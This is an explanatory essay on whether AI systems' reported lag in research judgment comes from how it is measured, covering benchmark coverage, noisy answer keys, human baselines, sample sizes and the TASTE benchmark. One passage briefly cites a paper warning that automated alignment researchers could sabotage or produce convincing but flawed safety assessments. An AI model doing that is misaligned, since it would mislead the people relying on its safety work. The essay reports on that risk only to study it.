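# Is AI's Lag in Research Judgment an Artifact of Measurement?

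## What does it mean to say that research taste comes last?

Research taste, or research judgment, is skill at choosing problems and experiments and deciding what results show. The term has become common in discussions of AI because AI systems, chiefly large language models that write and run programs on their own, now do much of the daily work of machine-learning research. Many people who build or study these systems say that the systems master execution first and taste last. Execution means writing code, running experiments and carrying out a plan that someone has already chosen.

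To measure programming skill, testers run a program against checks that it either passes or fails, which a computer can do in seconds. To measure judgment, they usually rely on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for the quality of a judgment, such as an expert's rating, a count of later citations, or an editor's decision to accept a paper. A reported lag in taste may therefore come from the machines, the tests, or both.

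### One small project, start to finish

Suppose a team trains a language model further on thousands of short customer-service chats and then finds that its score on arithmetic word problems has fallen from 80 percent to 62. The team has one month and three other puzzles on its list, so it must decide whether to pursue this one. An explanation will interest everyone who trains models if the drop reflects something general about how new training damages old skills, but only this team if it comes from a quirk of one set of chats. Deciding which questions are worth pursuing is called problem choice, and it is part of research taste. The team cannot test in advance whether it chose well, and even a year later it will not know what the other puzzles would have yielded.

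The next step is to design an experiment. The model may have lost some arithmetic ability, or it may have started giving short replies and stopped writing out its intermediate steps. The obvious experiment is to retrain it with arithmetic problems mixed into the chats. That takes a dozen training runs, and the score would probably rise under either explanation, so the team would learn little. A better experiment is to test the same model again without retraining it, this time with an instruction to write out its steps, which takes an afternoon.

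Then comes execution. Someone writes a script that gives the model 500 word problems with and without the instruction, extracts the final number from each reply and compares it with the correct answer. When the script crashes on replies that contain two numbers, someone fixes it. This work also takes small judgments, but they don't change the plan, and a colleague can check the work by rerunning it.

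With the instruction, the model gets 77 percent. The three-point gap from the original model's 80 means little, since chance alone can easily produce a difference of that size on 500 questions. The recovery is good evidence for the habit explanation only if writing out steps would not have helped the original model as well. If the original rises from 80 to 92 under the same instruction, the retrained model has lost more than the habit. Thinking of that control, and deciding whether to run it, write up the result or drop the question, again takes taste. Experimental taste is the part of research taste used to design experiments and interpret results once the team has settled on a problem.

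So three of the four stages depend mainly on taste, although execution may take most of the hours. The same split appears in everyday use of AI. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while the AI model, Claude, made most of the decisions about how to do it. This doesn't show that Claude has worse judgment about what to do, though, because a user who already knows what she wants will say so however good the model's judgment is.

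Definitions of taste differ in scope. In *My research process*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda uses the term broadly, to cover the intuitions and judgments that guide decisions throughout a project. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) defines it as the judgment of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try, leaving out interpretation. The difference matters because a system can be better at some parts of taste than others. When Zhong and colleagues compared AI-written research proposals with papers that human researchers later published, the proposals matched the papers far more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches.

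### Who says that taste comes last, and why

The most detailed statement from a leading AI company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that draws on internal data. It reports large gains in execution. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026; a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. About judgment, Favaro and Clark write: "An area of human comparative advantage, for now, is research taste and judgment." This includes picking the problems worth solving, telling sound results from doubtful ones and knowing when to give up on an approach. They call it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods can produce that capacity, but they also raise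 the possibility that taste is one more thing AI systems "fail at for a time, then get good at," as they did with explaining why a joke is funny.

Clark (2026) had made a similar distinction shortly before in *Automating AI Research*, published in his newsletter. He thought AI could already automate vast parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but that it was "not yet clear how much of AI research it can automate." Clark also co-wrote the Anthropic essay, so the two texts are not independent evidence.

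A year earlier, *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario from April 2025, had put the claim more sharply. In January 2027 of the scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain has a model that is almost as good as the top human experts at research engineering but only as good as the company's 25th-percentile scientist at taste. The scenario says taste is hard to train because of "longer feedback loops and less data availability." A coding model can attempt thousands of bugs overnight and learn from every pass and fail, but a choice of research direction takes months to show results, if it ever does, and nobody has a large dataset of such choices and their outcomes.

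Slow feedback is a plausible reason for AI's lag in research taste. But Nanda gives the same explanation for why people learn taste slowly, above all the skill of choosing a project. If slow feedback limits human judgment too, it explains why AI lags behind human experts only if AI systems need more feedback than people do to reach the same level of judgment.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, observe that AI has advanced fastest in sciences where outputs can be checked for correctness, whether by a proof checker, a test suite, or an experimental constraint on a protein's shape. Deciding which untested idea deserves attention comes before any of these checks, and no similar check exists for that decision.

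In *"Taste" Will Not Save You*, software engineer Philip Su (2026) argues that for some people, taste "merely means whatever the current AI isn't able to do for you." On that usage, taste comes last by definition, since each skill stops counting as taste once a machine has it. Su is writing mostly about software products, but his warning also applies to research, and the remedy is to define taste before looking at the scores.

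### Why the order matters

Forecasts of automated AI research depend on the order in which AI masters coding and research taste. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University policy center, calls increasingly automated AI research "a potential source of major strategic surprise," but notes that experts disagree about how likely the extreme scenarios are. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), one of the most explicit forecasts, puts coding first. In its first stage, AI comes to do all of a project's coding. In the second, its taste rises to that of the best human researcher, at which point it can automate all AI research and development. The length of the second stage depends partly on how good the AI's taste already is when the first one ends. After that, taste matters more and coding less, because the project runs short of computing power for experiments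 and gains most from picking better ones. In the fastest scenarios, improvements in taste alone are enough to accelerate progress.

None of this is evidence that taste comes last. Automating all of AI research includes, by definition, automating the coding, so the second milestone could never come before the first.

Plans for making AI safe also depend on the order. A prominent proposal is to hand a growing share of alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, to AI itself. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, treats this as an especially important use of AI labor. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that even if automated researchers sabotage nothing, they could produce convincing safety assessments with errors that nobody detects. This is because alignment research includes many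 "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgment goes wrong in systematic ways. If execution arrives well before judgment, people will have a great deal of such research to review. The order matters for funding as well. David Demitri Africa argues that the alignment field should stop funding capacity to implement ideas and invest in researchers with good taste, which is sound advice only while the lag lasts.

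### Three meanings of "last"

People who say that taste comes last may mean that AI systems score lower on tests of taste than on tests of other skills, that they are further behind human experts in taste, or that they will reach the human level in taste later. Only the last two meanings concern order.

Lower scores tell us almost nothing. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, fixes 93.9 percent of the bugs in SWE-Bench, a test built from real software problems, according to Clark. In a test by Gong and colleagues, AI models read a research idea in management and say which of four tiers of journal published it; the best model got 59.2 percent. That looks like a lag of almost 35 points. But blind guessing would score 25 percent on the second test, and the majority vote of a panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members scored 41.6. The model with the unimpressive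 number was well ahead of the human baseline, the human performance on the same test. (It was a small model that the researchers had trained on past publication records. Leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1 percent, behind the editors.)

A gap to human experts is more informative, provided that both gaps use a common unit, as the percentiles in *AI 2027* do. Even then, the result depends heavily on which human decisions are compared. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone on a detour, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64 percent of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of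 the time. Anthropic says that the first set is not a like-for-like comparison of people and machines. Someone who saw only one of these results could conclude that AI judgment had passed the human level, or that it was far below it.

A large gap in taste today doesn't establish that AI will reach human level in taste late, because skills improve at different speeds. Suppose a system is at the 80th percentile of human researchers in execution and gains 5 points a year, while in taste it is at the 40th percentile and gains 25. Its gap in taste is much larger today, yet it would reach the 95th percentile in taste in a little over two years and in execution in three. Showing that taste will come late requires repeated measurements on a fixed scale.

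### Two explanations for the same pattern

One explanation for the reported lag is measurability bias, a distortion in a system's skill profile (its pattern of strengths and weaknesses across research skills) that arises because some skills are easier to test or testers have better measures for them. If the experts who supply the "correct" answers on a taste test often disagree, even an excellent judge will lose marks. Some skills are hardly tested at all, and people can easily mistake the lack of a good test for a lack of the skill. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* criticizes forecasts of automated research because they "lean heavily on easy-to-measure things." In a 2026 study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers gave AI agents an alignment research task that they chose partly because proxies could measure success. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*,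 a practitioner's list of what still stops AI from doing research alone, predicts that every obstacle except "ideation and taste" will be overcome within the year, and says of that exception that "this is harder to test."

The other explanation is that AI systems really are worse at judgment, relative to people, for the reasons about feedback and data that *AI 2027* gives. Both explanations can be true at once, and poor measurement could make a modest but real lag look large. It may also hide a real lag, because raters who reward polished writing will overrate a system that writes well.

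The two explanations are hard to separate because both depend on how easily results can be checked. Tasks whose results people can check quickly, cheaply and with little dispute make both good tests and good training material. Either explanation would therefore lead us to expect AI to do worse where checking is hard, so observing that pattern doesn't distinguish between them. To separate them, researchers have to change the measure while keeping the skill the same, for instance by scoring one set of experimental choices first by expert opinion and then by how the experiments turned out. If the lag shrinks when the choices are scored by experimental results, part of it came from the measurement. Any lag that remains may reflect a real difference in skill.

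Judging which measure is better requires four terms from the theory of testing, which a driving test can illustrate. Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same result, such as whether two examiners in the same car reach the same verdict. Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it claims to measure. An exam that consisted only of parallel parking might be perfectly reliable and still be a poor measure of safe driving. Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later results, such as whether drivers with high marks later have fewer accidents. Convergent validity is whether different measures of the same ability agree, so that drivers who do well on the road also do well in a simulator and in their instructors' opinion.

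Tests of execution tend to do best on reliability, because a measured speedup doesn't depend on who measures it. Their construct validity is less secure, and Anthropic cautions against reading the 52-fold figure as a speedup of real-world AI training. Tests of judgment often have trouble with reliability. Gong and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 48 studies of peer review in which agreement between reviewers was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An average over many noisy reviewers can still carry a signal, but low reliability makes the other two checks more important: whether proposals that experts prefer turn out better when carried out, and whether ratings, citations and experimental outcomes rank the same AI systems in the same order. If the rankings differ, anyone who claims that taste comes last needs to specify the measure.

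## How can the way a skill is measured create or hide a lag?

Suppose an AI system is as good as a typical machine-learning researcher at both running experiments and choosing them. It has no lag in research judgment, but test makers could still produce a skill profile that shows a large one. With other tests, they could make a system with poor judgment look good. The result depends on which tasks they pick, how accurate their answer key is, whom they compare the system with, how many questions they ask, and how they define judgment.

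### Which tasks get tested

In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) writes that most AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, consist of tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In a real workplace, it is often unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterward about whether someone did it well. Choosing a research problem is this kind of work. In *TasteVal*, a benchmark of experimental taste, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) call implementation skills "extensively covered" by existing tests. They knew of no earlier benchmark that separated taste from coding, asked for decisions in advance and then scored them by what happened.

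A skill that nobody tests has no score, so thin coverage can't by itself push the score for taste down. It does its damage mostly by pushing execution up. Suppose an AI system completes 90 percent of short, checkable coding jobs but only 50 percent of long, messy ones, while typical researchers complete 70 percent of each. In a job that mixes the two equally, the system and the researchers are level at 70. On a test where nine tasks in ten are short, the system scores 86 and the researchers still score 70. If the system is also level with researchers in judgment, testers will report that its judgment lags its coding, and the whole of that lag comes from their choice of coding tasks. (Developers also train their systems on tasks they can score, but a lag that arises that way is real.)

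*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the largest check of construct validity in language-model benchmarks, offers evidence on how common such choices are. The study started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model cut them further to 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For every paper, an expert recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it was scored and what the paper claimed from the results.

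Seventy-eight percent of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 81 percent relied at least partly on exact matching, which counts an answer only if it is identical to a stored one, while 13 percent used human ratings. Only 16 percent reported uncertainty or ran a statistical test when they compared models. Fifty-three percent offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 32 percent included a comparison with people.

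Exact matching needs an answer written beforehand, which rules out most questions about what is worth doing. To that extent, the review supports the complaint about coverage. But Bean and colleagues didn't sort benchmarks into execution and taste, and the weaknesses they found also affect tests of coding and reasoning, so the review gives no reason to trust the high scores more than the low ones. It also leaves out tests that companies publish outside conferences. When a second expert coded 46 of the papers, agreement beyond chance was middling, at 0.52 out of a possible 1.

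### When the answer key is wrong

Tests of taste often show a judge two research ideas and ask which is better. Somebody has to decide the right answers, and that person will sometimes be wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the judge picks the better idea and *q* the probability that the key does. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that knowing where the key is wrong tells us nothing about where the judge is wrong. They agree if both are right, which has probability *pq*. They also agree if both are wrong, because with two options there is only one wrong answer to give, and that has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). So:

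agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

A judge who is right 80 percent of the time scores 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.02 = 0.788, or about 79 percent, against an answer key that is 98 percent accurate. Against a key that is 65 percent accurate, the same judge scores 0.80 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.35 = 0.59, or 59 percent. If the first test were about finding bugs and the second about choosing research ideas, comparing the scores would show a 20-point lag in choosing research ideas, entirely because the second key is less accurate.

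A perfect judge, with *p* = 1, scores exactly *q*. This is the noise ceiling, the highest score a perfect judge could get when the answer key contains errors. On the test with the 65 percent key, the ceiling is 65, so a reader who assumes the maximum is 100 will badly underrate anyone who scores 60.

Tests with factual answers also have ceilings, though higher ones. Lee reports that about 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a once-popular exam for language models, contain errors, so a model that answered every question correctly would score only around 93 percent. Ceilings also apply when people give ratings instead of picking a winner. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (Uto, 2026) derives the limit for essay-grading software, which is usually tested against a key made by averaging two human graders' marks. Even a perfect grader's correlation with that key can't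 exceed the square root of the key's reliability. In the noisiest of Uto's simulations, a grader that gave every essay its true mark reached an agreement of only 0.80 with the key, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Why random errors don't put AI behind people

So far this looks like a good explanation of the lag in taste. It runs into trouble as soon as people take the same test, because they have to face the same bad key. The formula can be rearranged:

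agreement = ½ + (2*q* − 1)(*p* − ½)

Here *p* − ½ is the judge's true lead over coin-tossing. The key multiplies that lead by 2*q* − 1, and it does so for every judge, human or machine. The difference between any two judges shrinks by the same factor. Suppose a human expert is right 90 percent of the time and an AI system 80 percent:

| Accuracy of the key | Expert's score | AI system's score | Gap |
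|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90.0 | 80.0 | 10.0 |
| 98% | 88.4 | 78.8 | 9.6 |
| 80% | 74.0 | 68.0 | 6.0 |
| 65% | 62.0 | 59.0 | 3.0 |

Independent random errors in the key therefore lower raw scores but narrow the gap between AI systems and people. They can't create or reverse a gap. If AI systems trail human experts by more in taste than in coding, these errors don't explain the difference, because they would have made the deficit in taste look smaller than it is. They could, however, make a real lag harder to detect. In the bottom row of the table, a tester would need more than ten times as many questions as in the 98 percent row to be equally sure that the expert is better.

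Studies outside research taste support this. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark that asks models how a program's running time grows with its input, notes that a wrong label is wrong for every model. Treating the errors as independent across models overstated the random variation in the difference between two models' scores by a factor of 1.8 to 3. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they compare two diagnostic tests against an imperfect reference test. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between the two tests was usually fairly accurate, and was strongly biased only when one test tended to make the same errors as the reference and the other didn't.

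### Mistakes that experts share

That exception may well apply to research taste. The people who write the answer key and the people who supply the human baseline often come from the same field, read the same papers and admire the same kinds of project. If they also share the same blind spots, the scoring rewards human experts for repeating the key's mistakes and penalizes an AI system for getting those questions right.

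An answer key with errors can make an AI system score below an expert who is no better at judging ideas. Suppose a test has 100 pairs of ideas, the key is wrong on 20 of them, and the expert and the AI system are each right on 80. The expert was trained in the same tradition as the key's author, and 15 of the expert's 20 mistakes fall on pairs where the key is also wrong. The expert agrees with the key on 75 pairs where both are right and 15 where both are wrong, and so scores 90. The AI system's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. It agrees with the key on 64 pairs where both are right and 4 where both are wrong, and so scores 68, 22 points below the expert. A perfect judge would score 80, which is also lower than the expert's score.

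Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, gives a similar calculation for satellite images and medical tests. Suppose a classifier is truly right 80 percent of the time and is scored against a key that is right 90 percent of the time. It appears to be 74 percent accurate if its errors are independent of the key's, and 90 percent accurate if it repeats all of the key's errors. Foody also simulated a classifier with no more skill than a coin toss and a key that was 30 percent wrong. When the two shared those errors, the classifier scored as high as 0.65 on a measure where 0 means no skill.

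*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical study of human labeling, found that errors varied much more from document to document than from labeler to labeler. Labelers made more errors on ambiguous documents, a pattern the study describes as shared confusion. Those documents weren't research proposals, but proposals are probably at least as ambiguous. Shared errors are therefore a concern for any benchmark whose answer key and human score come from one pool of researchers, as they do in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), a test of judgment about safety research. Agreement alone can't show how much of a measured gap comes from shared errors, because two experts who agree may both be wrong.

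### Which people count as human level

The choice of human baseline can change the verdict on a model more than any error in the answer key. In *WordPolo* (2026), a test built from word puzzles, three people tried the same 50 puzzles and solved 48, 72 and 100 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 62 percent, so it beat one person and trailed the other two by 10 and 38 percentage points.

Test makers disagree about which people to compare AI with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. METR, a research group, hires programmers and records how long software tasks take them. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience in the area of their task, paid them to read up on it beforehand, and used the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks as the baseline. This baseline is demanding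 because, with an average of three experts per task, a system exactly as good as a typical expert would lose to the best of the three on about three tasks out of four.

Each of these choices can be sensible for its own purpose, but combining them into one profile can be misleading. If a system is at the 70th percentile of working researchers in both coding and taste, but its code is compared with an average programmer's and its ideas with a famous scientist's, it will seem to have mastered coding and to be far from mastering taste. People easily make this mismatched comparison when they talk informally about taste, because they associate it with exceptional scientists, while nobody considers writing a working script a mark of genius.

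Testers can also set the human baseline too low by accident. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, asks companies to state how much time their human participants had and what resources they could use. People who are rushed or lack their usual tools will do worse than they could, which will make the AI system look better by comparison.

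### How few questions delay the date of parity

A small test can delay the evidence that an AI system has caught up with experts. Suppose experts are known to score 70 percent and the system gains 10 points a year. On a 100-question test, chance alone can move its score by up to 9 points in either direction (the usual 95 percent margin), so the system has to reach about 79 before its lead is statistically clear. That happens almost 11 months after it truly reaches 70. With 10,000 questions, the margin is less than 1 point and the wait is about a month. If AI reached the human level in two skills on the same day, the skill measured with the smaller test would seem to lag by about ten months.

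Tests of judgment tend to be small because experts are expensive. Each human attempt at a *TasteVal* task cost about $9,100 on average. Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste by dividing the computing time the best human attempt needed to reach a score by the time a model needs to reach the same score, so 1 means parity and 2 means the model needs half the time. Claude Opus 5.0 scored 1.29, GPT-6 Astra 1.60 and Claude Fable 5.1 1.72. All three are above parity, but the lower ends of their 95 percent intervals fall between 0.69 and 0.77, so the results don't establish that any of them beat the best human attempt. In the standard setup, only Claude Opus 5.5, at 2.30, had an interval entirely above 1. The delay between scoring above parity and showing it with statistical confidence is short here, because the score has recently doubled about every three months. At that rate, going from 1.29 to 2.30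 takes about two and a half months. The delay would be much longer for a skill that improved more slowly.

A small sample can also hide a lag. For the 11 months before the system in the example reached 70, the same 100 questions would have been too few to show that it was behind. Small samples delay proof that a system matches experts, but they create a lag only if people treat the lack of proof as proof that the system is behind.

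Execution is also hard to measure precisely. In early 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved so many of the hardest tasks that few were left to mark its upper limit. In *WordPolo*, one model solved 36 percent of the 50-puzzle set but 18 percent of the full 1,500. Even with a few thousand questions, a 2-point difference between two models is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software package for comparing models.

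Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't make up for poor scoring. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined four benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. On three of them, two judges with 30 questions gave more reliable results than one judge could with any number of questions.

### Taste as whatever is left

The problems above all distort scores. The last way to create a lag is to change which scores count. Su complains that people use "taste" for whatever AI can't yet do, and loose definitions make this easy. A forum wiki entry, *Research Taste*, defines it as "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry." If a system finds productive lines of inquiry by patient calculation, a critic can say that this isn't intuition and therefore isn't taste. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure taste, looked instead at the ability to choose good projects, and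 judged this by how fast papers collect citations. A system could meet one of these definitions but not the other.

Measuring a skill by what organizations delegate to machines can also create an apparent lag. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, cites a risk assessment that found no sign of leading AI companies relying on AI agents to set research agendas, and remarks that "the step that has not been delegated is close to what researchers call taste." That may be so, but managers keep decisions for themselves for many reasons, including accountability, so a lack of delegation is weak evidence about what a machine could do. Kanke's own test avoids this problem by defining taste independently of delegation, as the judgment of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their outcomes are known.

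Treating invention as the test of research taste can make AI appear to lag if human experts aren't held to the same standard. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model check 540 of the AI systems' solutions, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The same check found none in the human experts' solutions either. Invention may be worth testing, and it may be where AI is weakest, but a test of it needs its own tasks and its own human baseline. A low score on that test wouldn't cancel a high score on choosing experiments.

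### Errors in AI's favor

Measurement can also hide a lag by overstating a model's skill. When a test is scored against expert verdicts, a model trained on past verdicts can learn the experts' errors and score well for reproducing them. This may explain some of the success of the small model that Gong and colleagues trained on publication records, which beat a panel of editors at guessing where papers had appeared. The model had learned the habits of journals, and its score doesn't show how many of those habits were good.

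Judges who see the same evidence also tend to make the same mistakes. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI that looks for infections at the roots of teeth, warns about studies in which experts decide the correct answers from the same X-ray that the AI examines. If an infection doesn't show on the X-ray, both will miss it, and they will agree. Similarly, raters of a research proposal see only the text and not the experiment, so polished writing can sway them. Kanke recalls that experts once rated ideas from language models as more novel than human ones, but this advantage vanished after researchers carried the ideas out.

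Some comparisons with people make software look better than it is. In the same simulation in which a perfect essay grader reached 0.80, Uto found that two human graders agreed with each other at only 0.48. Software with as much error as one human grader would reach about 0.56, because its marks are compared with the average of two people's marks, which is less noisy than either person's alone. A tester who compares 0.56 with 0.48 will conclude that the software is better than a human grader when it is only equally accurate.

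Rechecking the answer key can also introduce bias if it covers only the cases where models and annotators disagree. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined 46 cases in which the best models had disagreed with human annotators, and found that many of the supposed model errors were the annotators' mistakes. Correcting them would have raised one model's accuracy to 91 percent. The paper does not claim that figure because nobody had rechecked the cases where model and annotator agreed, some of which were presumably also wrong.

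Finally, a model may have seen the answers, since benchmarks and their solutions circulate on the internet and developers train models on internet text. Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and report that models did markedly worse when researchers wrote fresh problems of the same kind. A test that asks which of two published ideas worked better has the same weakness if the model read about the outcome in training, which a researcher choosing at the time could not have done. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret for this reason. Leaked coding solutions make research taste look further behind coding than it is, while leaked research outcomes make it look closer, so the net effect on the apparent lag depends on which leaks are worse.

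## How far can expert ratings serve as the yardstick?

Testers can't directly check how good experts' preferences between research ideas are, but they can measure how often experts agree. *TASTE*, a test of judgment about AI safety research that Baig and colleagues published in August 2026, is especially useful here because they measured agreement at each stage of building it.

### From ten researchers to 92 pairs

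The team began with 93 project proposals that human researchers had written for a fellowship program at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted these proposals. The team added some questions of its own and discarded the weaker ones, which left 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. Several rounds of mostly automated selection cut these to three per question, or 135 in all, each about 280 words long.

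Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. For each question, four of them read the three proposals, scored each from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Because the two pairs didn't talk to each other, Baig and colleagues could check one pair's preferences against the other's.

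Before the discussions, raters from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, which is within the margin of error of the 50 percent expected by chance. Afterward, they agreed 49 percent of the time. Among preferences that a rater held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59 percent before the discussions to 68 percent after, but with only about 70 comparisons at each stage, that rise could be due to chance.

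For more material, the team also compared proposals written for different questions. It kept a pair only if one rater had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores, and it used no proposal in more than ten pairs. That left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals, with the rater's preference as the correct answer. To estimate how experts would do on the test, Baig and colleagues drew a random score for each proposal from raters who had not discussed it with the first rater, then checked which proposal scored higher. These simulated experts matched the first rater's preference 77 percent of the time. On the 50 pairs where a single other rater had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues reported 83 percent agreement.

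Of the 19 AI models tested, the best, Claude Fable 5, matched the key on 60 percent of pairs, and the worst matched it on 41 percent. The margin of error was about plus or minus 10 points, so even Fable 5 barely beat guessing. All 19 models came out between October 2025 and July 2026, so the results don't cover the strongest current models.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Both 77 and 60 percent are rates of agreement with a key that is itself sometimes wrong. The formula for agreement depends on *p*, the judge's accuracy, and *q*, the key's. If all experts are equally accurate and their errors are independent, *p* = *q*, and the formula gives:

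*p* = ½ + √((agreement − ½) / 2)

| Expert preferences | Agreement | Implied accuracy of an expert |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 62% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 80% |
| Final 92 pairs | 77% | 87% |

The last column is also the noise ceiling. If the team had used first impressions as its answer key, a perfect judge would have scored 62 percent, and a model that scored 60 percent would actually have been right about 91 percent of the time.

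A score of 60 percent is much less impressive against the final key. With *q* at 87 percent, Fable 5's accuracy works out to about 64 percent, so correcting for random errors in the key widens the gap between the experts and the model from 17 points to 23. Fable 5 also got only 64 percent right on the 63 pairs where most of the other raters' scores agreed with the key. If errors are independent, the key should be right on about 98 percent of those pairs.

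These estimates are rough. Fable 5's margin of error alone puts its accuracy anywhere from 50 to 77 percent. The estimates are also sensitive to small changes in how often experts agree when agreement is close to chance. If agreement rises from 50 to 55 percent, the experts go from guessing to being right about 66 percent of the time.

The formula's assumption that the experts are equally accurate is probably wrong too, because the key comes from confident raters, while the simulated experts could have any level of confidence. If the key were right 95 percent of the time, 77 percent agreement would mean that the other experts were right 80 percent of the time and Fable 5 was right 61 percent of the time.

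Pairs also differ in difficulty. Suppose 54 percent of them are obvious to every expert and all the experts guess on the rest. Agreement would again be 77 percent (54 plus half of 46), but each expert would be right only 77 percent of the time. The ceiling would also be 77 percent, so a perfect judge could score no higher than the experts.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because the raters came from two organizations in the same small field and worked from the same written guidance. A much larger study found one way experts could come to share mistakes. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-written hypotheses based on the scientists' own recent preprints, and 6,749 replied. They considered hypotheses that resembled their own less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true,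 and they were more willing to adopt them. That may be sound judgment, since a scientist's own hypothesis may well be the best available. But the same preference would also make experts from one tradition agree with each other and mark down an outsider's ideas, whatever their quality.

Finally, the formula assumes that every pair has a right answer. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17 percent, someone misread the proposal, in 6 percent the text confused both raters, and in 9 percent one rater didn't know about earlier work. More time or clearer writing could remove most of these. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, which an experiment might settle. But 21 percent arose because the raters gave different weight to importance,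 tractability and novelty. If one researcher prefers a modest project that will probably work and another prefers a long shot, neither is necessarily wrong, nor is a model that rates the long shot higher.

### What the test leaves out

In each of the final pairs, a confident expert saw a large difference in quality. Real choices are often closer, because a team discards its weak ideas early and then chooses between two decent ones. When raters held a preference with medium confidence, agreement after discussion was 42 percent, so many close calls have no expert consensus to test a model against. Outstanding proposals are also scarce. Only 20 of the 1,071 scores in the full dataset were a 5, the level of an experienced full-time researcher. *TASTE* therefore mostly tests whether a judge can tell a weak proposal from a reasonable one.

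The final result also depends on a few people and proposals. Three of the ten raters supplied 79 of the 92 correct answers, and one of them supplied 38. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without those 40 pairs, the experts' figure falls to 70 percent and Fable 5's rises to 62. With only 52 pairs left, a gap of 8 points could easily be due to chance.

The raters had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals and another hour to discuss them, or only about ten minutes per proposal. The team's separate comparison, without discussion, suggests that quick ratings may reveal little. Raters chose between proposals from the elaborate AI pipeline and paraphrased human ones, and also between the pipeline's proposals and those of Opus 4.6 without it. The pipeline won about half the time in both cases, which would put human researchers' proposals level with those of a simply prompted model if the ratings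 were reliable. But the raters agreed with one another only about half the time, and Baig and colleagues concluded that the raters had needed more time and a discussion.

Comparing the experts with AI is complicated because the experts discussed the proposals with a partner and the models did not. Before the discussions, experts' strong preferences, those with a two-point gap, matched other raters' preferences 59 percent of the time on pairs from different questions. By the formula, a lone expert would then be about 71 percent accurate. This estimate isn't based on exactly the 92 test pairs, but it is within Fable 5's margin of error. The study gives good evidence that experts who had discussed the proposals did better than the models, but much weaker evidence that an expert working alone would.

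Using a model to write and preselect the proposals may also have put AI at a disadvantage. If a university admits only applicants with top exam marks, those marks will do little to predict which of its students do best. Opus 4.6, which scored 45 percent on the test, had helped to discard proposals it judged weak, so it may have had trouble telling the remaining ones apart. Other models may share its blind spots, whereas the human raters took little part in the selection. The size of this effect is unknown because the experts never rated the discarded proposals. The rating scale may have added another bias, since it defined a 1 as a typical idea from a language model, although raters were instructed not to mark proposals down merely for sounding like a model's work.

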